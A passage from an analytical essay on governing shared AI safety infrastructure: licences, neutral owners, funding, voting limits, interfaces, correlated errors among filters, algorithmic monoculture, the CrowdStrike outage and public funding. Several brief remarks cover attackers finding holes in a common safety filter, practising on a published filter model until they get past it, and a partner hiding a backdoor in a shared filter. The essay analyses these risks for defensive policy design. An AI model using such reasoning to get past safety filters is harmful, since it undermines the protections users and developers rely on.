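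If all ten developers moved together, each would keep the 9 and end up with 15, so none would pay more than 4 to stay. The limit is also 4 if the two benchmarks interoperate, meaning that a score on one converts reliably into a score on the other. A developer can then move alone and still keep the 9, so nobody has to organise a joint move.

The rules affect different parts of this sum. If the layer had no rival, a developer would tolerate a fee of up to 19. An irrevocable licence lets somebody build a rival from copied code, which lowers the limit to 13. A common interface lowers it to 4, and data that is easy to export might reduce the switching cost to 1. Equal terms stop the owner from charging locked-in developers 13 while offering newcomers a lower fee. Neutral ownership, mixed funding and fair voting don't change the limit, but they make a fee that high less likely.

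### Licences and patent promises

An irrevocable licence stops an owner from taking back what it has given away. HashiCorp could put new versions of Terraform under a stricter licence, but it couldn't reclaim the old ones, so OpenTofu could build on them. The Rambus case is a good reason to settle patent rights at the same time. A useful patent promise would cover the finished standard and bind anyone who later buys the patents.

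Android is the main case against relying on a licence. Google published the code, but phone makers still needed Google's apps. A licence protects users only if it covers everything needed for a working copy. For Promptfoo, that would include the tests that run on the company's servers.

Irrevocability also has a cost. If a published collection of attacks turns out to help criminals more than developers, nobody can recall it.

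### A neutral owner

Neutral ownership makes it harder for a company to gain control of a safety tool by buying the organisation that owns it. If a non-profit had owned Promptfoo's name and servers, OpenAI could have hired the developers but couldn't simply have bought the main version of the program. Kubernetes, a program for running software across many computers, has an elected committee of seven that controls access to its code. The committee also works with the foundation that hosts the project to decide which products may use the Kubernetes name.

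An owner's neutrality depends on who controls it. Anyone can join the technical community of the Open Container Initiative, which sets common formats for packaging software, but its corporate members vote on the board that handles trademark and certification. This is a reasonable way to fund the work, but in AI safety it could let developers decide whether their competitors are certified.

Let's Encrypt both supports this rule and shows its limits. Nobody can buy the non-profit that runs it, but browser makers can still make its certificates useless.

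### Several funders

Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to have enough funders that losing one would slow maintenance rather than end the service. Suppose the service costs $4 million a year. If one company pays 80% and leaves, $800,000 remains, compared with $3.2 million if one of five equal funders leaves. The scare over CVE's single government contract supports this rule.

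Hundreds of companies could have paid for OpenSSL, but hardly any did. When so few companies contribute, limiting each funder's share can make the shortage worse. Suppose one company offers $3 million, everyone else together offers $1 million, and no funder may supply more than a quarter of the budget. The project can then accept only about $333,000 from the company, so its budget is $1.33 million instead of $4 million. It would be better to let one company pay most of the cost at first and lower its permitted share each year.

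The funders should also differ from each other. Five AI companies might all cut their spending in the same bad year.

### Votes

A limit on seats stops one company from filling a committee with its employees. Prometheus, a program for monitoring computer systems, allows no more than two people from the same organisation or group of companies on its steering committee. By contrast, Valkey's *Leadership* page lists nine committee members, three of whom, including the chair, work for Amazon's cloud business. This isn't improper, since the committee consists of people who maintain the code, but it shows that a company can end up with many of the votes because its employees do much of the work.

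Exceptions can weaken a limit. OpenBMC, which develops control software for servers, also has a limit of two, but drops it when candidates stand unopposed. A small project may struggle to find enough candidates, so a company could gain extra seats because nobody else runs. The CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, recommends elected committees of this kind for projects with at least 20 maintainers and a simpler structure for smaller ones. Many safety tools probably have fewer than that.

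A limit on each company's seats also doesn't stop several companies from voting together. On a seven-member committee, two companies with two seats each have a majority. The planned Standards Authority has three founders, so it would need a joint limit, for example a third of the seats for all companies that sell AI models. Someone other than those companies would have to choose the remaining members. The OpenInfra Foundation offers a partial model. Its individual members elect their own block of board seats, and the size of the block depends on the number of top-tier corporate members.

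Even a perfect voting system can't control what members do outside it. Apple, for example, used its own browser to override the vote on web certificates.

### Data and interfaces

If users can export their data and connect to a rival through the same interface, the owner can't keep them just by making it tedious to leave. Websites that use Let's Encrypt, for example, can send the same kind of request to another certificate issuer. Version numbers also help users who leave, because they can see which version of a test produced an old result. In a popular testing program run by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, contributors raise a test's version number whenever they make a change that would spoil comparisons with earlier results.

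PhotoDNA's signatures show that some data isn't portable, since few organisations may legally keep the images needed to convert them.

Privacy is another limit. Hartmann and colleagues want a future toxicity filter to consider who is speaking, to whom, and what they said before. That would help it tell an insult from a joke between friends, but it would also hold much more personal data, and each export could leak that data. So it makes sense to let users export their settings, written policies and test results, but to be much more careful with other people's messages.

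### Equal terms

An equal-access rule prevents an owner from shutting out a competitor or giving it worse terms. Google's agreements with Android phone makers are the strongest example of why this rule is needed, and Perspective's opaque criteria for approving users are a milder one.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme is the best argument against a simple version of the equal-terms rule, which would give criminals the same access as defenders. For dangerous tools, equal terms should mean published conditions, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone who doesn't compete with the applicant. Microsoft partly meets this standard by using an outside service to vet PhotoDNA applicants.

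Equal terms may still favour large companies, because they can afford a fixed fee more easily. Fees based on revenue would be fairer, although the largest companies would then supply most of the money.

### What a fork can't replace

Copying works well for a program like Terraform, but much less well for three parts of a safety layer.

The most valuable part of a live data exchange is the data its members will send next. Suppose six developers each contribute five warnings a month, so each receives 25 from the others. If two of them copy the software and start their own exchange, the split hurts all six. The two that leave each receive only 5 warnings a month, and the four that stay each receive 15.

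An auditor's reputation is also hard to copy. A competitor can use the same checklist, but customers trust an auditor because years of its work have turned out to be sound. It therefore matters more who owns the auditor's name than who owns the checklist.

A standard is hardest to leave when the law requires it. If a law names one body's standard, a developer that follows a safer, modified copy may be breaking the law. Legislators can avoid this by requiring a result instead of a particular standard, or by recognising several bodies, as the American government did with electrical testing laboratories.

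### Is one system better than several?

Even a perfectly governed safety system can fail, and if it is shared, the failure can affect all its users at once. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that the engineer who led Perspective, the moderation tool, said Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to check their models or clean their training data. If Perspective misses something harmful, four of the main developers could therefore miss it too.

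Suppose five developers each use a filter that misses 2% of attacks. If the filters fail independently, an attack has about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of getting past at least one of them and about a 1 in 300 million chance of getting past all five. If the developers all use one common filter, an attack has a 2% chance of getting through, and when it does, it gets through at all five. In both cases, an attack gets through at an average of 0.1 developers.

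Whether one common filter or several separate filters are safer depends on the harm. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one model to answer, so a common filter is safer. If attackers want to disrupt as many services as possible, separate filters are safer. A hole in a common filter is also more useful to an attacker, because it works everywhere until somebody closes it.

Developers can get most of both benefits by running the common filter and their own. An attack then has to get past two independent filters. It succeeds against any one developer 0.04% of the time and against at least one of the five about 0.19% of the time. The drawbacks are the cost of a second filter and more false alarms. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, the two together block about 2%.

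### Are different filters really independent?

Buying filters from different companies may not help much, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random guessing would give 33%. After allowing for other similarities, sharing a developer raised the agreement by only about 2 to 7 percentage points across two question sets. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes.

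*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in 568 forecasting questions. The errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Running the same model repeatedly is even less useful. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

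None of these studies tested safety filters, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that two models may agree simply because both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. The reason matters to researchers measuring how similar the models are, but for a developer, shared misses are a problem whatever causes them. Suppose one attack in ten is hard, each filter misses 20% of the hard ones, and no filter misses an easy one. Each filter still misses 2% of attacks overall, but all five miss the same attack about once in 31,000 attempts, which is 10,000 times as often as they would if all attacks were equally hard.

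Correlated mistakes also affect grading. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade the answers of others and found that each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. In some cases the inflation was much larger for models from the judge's own company. A benchmark with a neutral owner would still have this problem if it used one developer's model as the judge.

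### When a better tool gives worse results

Sharing a tool can make a group worse off even if the tool is more accurate and nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking of candidates.

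In a simplified version, one candidate is worth 10 and the others are worth nothing. The algorithm ranks the good candidate first 70% of the time, while each recruiter does so 50% of the time, and otherwise the good candidate comes last. If both firms use recruiters, at least one recruiter finds the candidate 75% of the time, so each firm gains 3.75 on average. If both use the algorithm, each gains 3.5. Yet the algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does:

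| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Own recruiter** | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| **Algorithm** | 5.25 | 3.5 |

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) generalises the model and shows that firms choosing for themselves lose at most half of the best possible total, as long as every source of advice is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as to reverse them. If advice can be arbitrarily biased, the loss has no limit.

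The hiring result is more relevant to finding flaws than to filtering, because a firm needs to find one good candidate while a filter has to stop every attack. Two independent testers that each find half of a model's flaws will together find 75% of them, more than a shared test that finds 70%. So there is a stronger case for several testers than for several filters.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security software is a good comparison for a hosted filter because the company sends it new instructions for detecting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), an update on 19 July 2024 contained 21 data fields where the program expected 20. The program tried to read memory outside its permitted range and the computers crashed, although four earlier updates of the same kind had worked.

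The CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024). In *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* (Gately, 2024), a Microsoft vice president explained the damage by pointing out that many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Hospitals cancelled surgeries, airlines grounded planes and some emergency call centres were down for hours, according to Communications of the ACM. A safety tool can therefore cause widespread harm without having anything close to a monopoly.

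CrowdStrike now releases such updates to one group of computers at a time and gives customers more control over them. If it had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. Customers can also pause updates, but CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warns that the software then becomes less effective over time. A frozen copy of a hosted filter would also become less effective.

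### Sharing the interface instead of the filter

Developers could agree on how a program sends a message to a filter and how the filter returns its result, then each choose their own filter. They could still compare results on common tests, and they could add a second filter or replace a bad one without rebuilding their products. This is probably the best arrangement for most of the software in a safety layer.

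A shared interface doesn't guarantee variety among filters. For many tasks there are equally accurate models that make different mistakes, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that training often fails to produce them without deliberate effort. Developers would have to test whether two filters miss the same attacks before paying for both. Someone also has to maintain the interface, and a flaw in it would affect every filter that uses it. But an interface changes less often than a filter, so whoever maintains it has fewer chances to cause trouble.

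### Public money

Unlike an ordinary program, which costs little to run once copied, a copied AI model needs expensive computers every day. Tan and colleagues therefore argue that open-source AI "must go public", with governments paying to run and maintain open models as well as train them. The Public AI Network (2024), to which Tan belongs, wants these systems to have permanent funding and protection from private takeover.

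A successor to Perspective could be expensive to run. At a hundredth of a cent per request, handling Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day would cost about $18 million a year, nearly twice the budget of the American government's AI testing centre. Companies don't earn much from this kind of work, so public money makes more sense here than for commercial AI in general.

Tan and colleagues describe four ways in which governments already support AI, and these differ a lot in who ends up in control:

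- A government can pay private laboratories for models and computing power, which leaves the companies in charge of much of the system.
- Universities and civic groups can build systems together, as in Canada and New York State. This spreads control most widely.
- A state can closely control its companies, as China does.
- A government can provide the service itself. Sweden, for example, developed a model for Nordic languages.

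Tan and colleagues answer the objection that public projects are slow and easy to capture by noting that CERN, GPS and the internet all came out of public institutions. But those are some of the most successful examples available. ITER, a fusion project that pools money from rival powers, is nine years behind schedule, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that companies such as Meta would benefit if governments paid to run open models, so public money could strengthen some of the companies it is supposed to counterbalance.

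Public funding would also make developers depend on governments, exposing them to the risk that CVE's users faced. An irrevocable licence limits the damage. Users of Inspect, for example, could keep the program if the British government stopped supporting it. An endowment would also offer protection, but a service that costs $5 million a year would need about $125 million up front if it could safely spend 4% of the fund each year.

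Several governments could also share the cost, though they may not trust each other. Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements are the areas best suited to cooperation between rival states. A common format for incident reports would therefore be easier to fund jointly than a common filter, because one partner might hide a backdoor in the filter.

### Two designs that follow the rules

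| Rule | Hosted filter | Industry standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Licence and patents | Anyone may keep and run the model | Anyone may use the standard, and members license the necessary patents for free |
| Neutral owner | A non-profit owns the name and servers | A non-profit owns the certification mark and sells no audits |
| Funders | No funder pays more than a quarter | The same limit, with fees based on revenue |
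| Votes | Companies that sell AI models share at most a third of the seats | The same limit, with outsiders choosing the other members |
| Data and interfaces | Numbered versions and a common request format | Audit results that other bodies can check and accept |
| Access | Published conditions and independent appeals | The same tests and fee formula for members and outsiders |

The filter would be much better than Perspective because researchers could keep the version they used and no single company could close the service. If the service closed anyway, users' copies would get worse each month at catching new attacks, and small forums might not have the computers to run them. Publishing the model also lets attackers practise on their own copy until they find a way past it. The operator could keep the newest version private for a few months, but users would then depend on the operator for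 the version they need most.

Hartmann and colleagues propose that three scholarly associations set up a permanent group that could take over tools their owners abandon. They haven't estimated the cost.

The standards body would have more serious problems. Limiting each funder to a quarter of the budget would require at least four funders, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't pay for it by themselves. Revenue-based fees would make that limit harder to meet, because the largest companies would owe the most. Independent board members would also depend on the developers for much of what they know about the newest models.

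The biggest problem is that the right to leave may be worthless. If hospitals and insurers insist on the body's certificate, a developer that dislikes its decisions can't realistically leave, like the benchmark user who will pay up to 19 when there is no rival to switch to. After losing a vote, a founder with a popular cloud service could also impose its own requirements on that service, as Apple did with its browser. The developers could promise to accept an outside arbitrator's decisions, but a company that broke the promise might only face a lawsuit. An appeal that no founder can ignore would require a public authority with legal power over the body, which the developers can't create by writing better rules for themselves.
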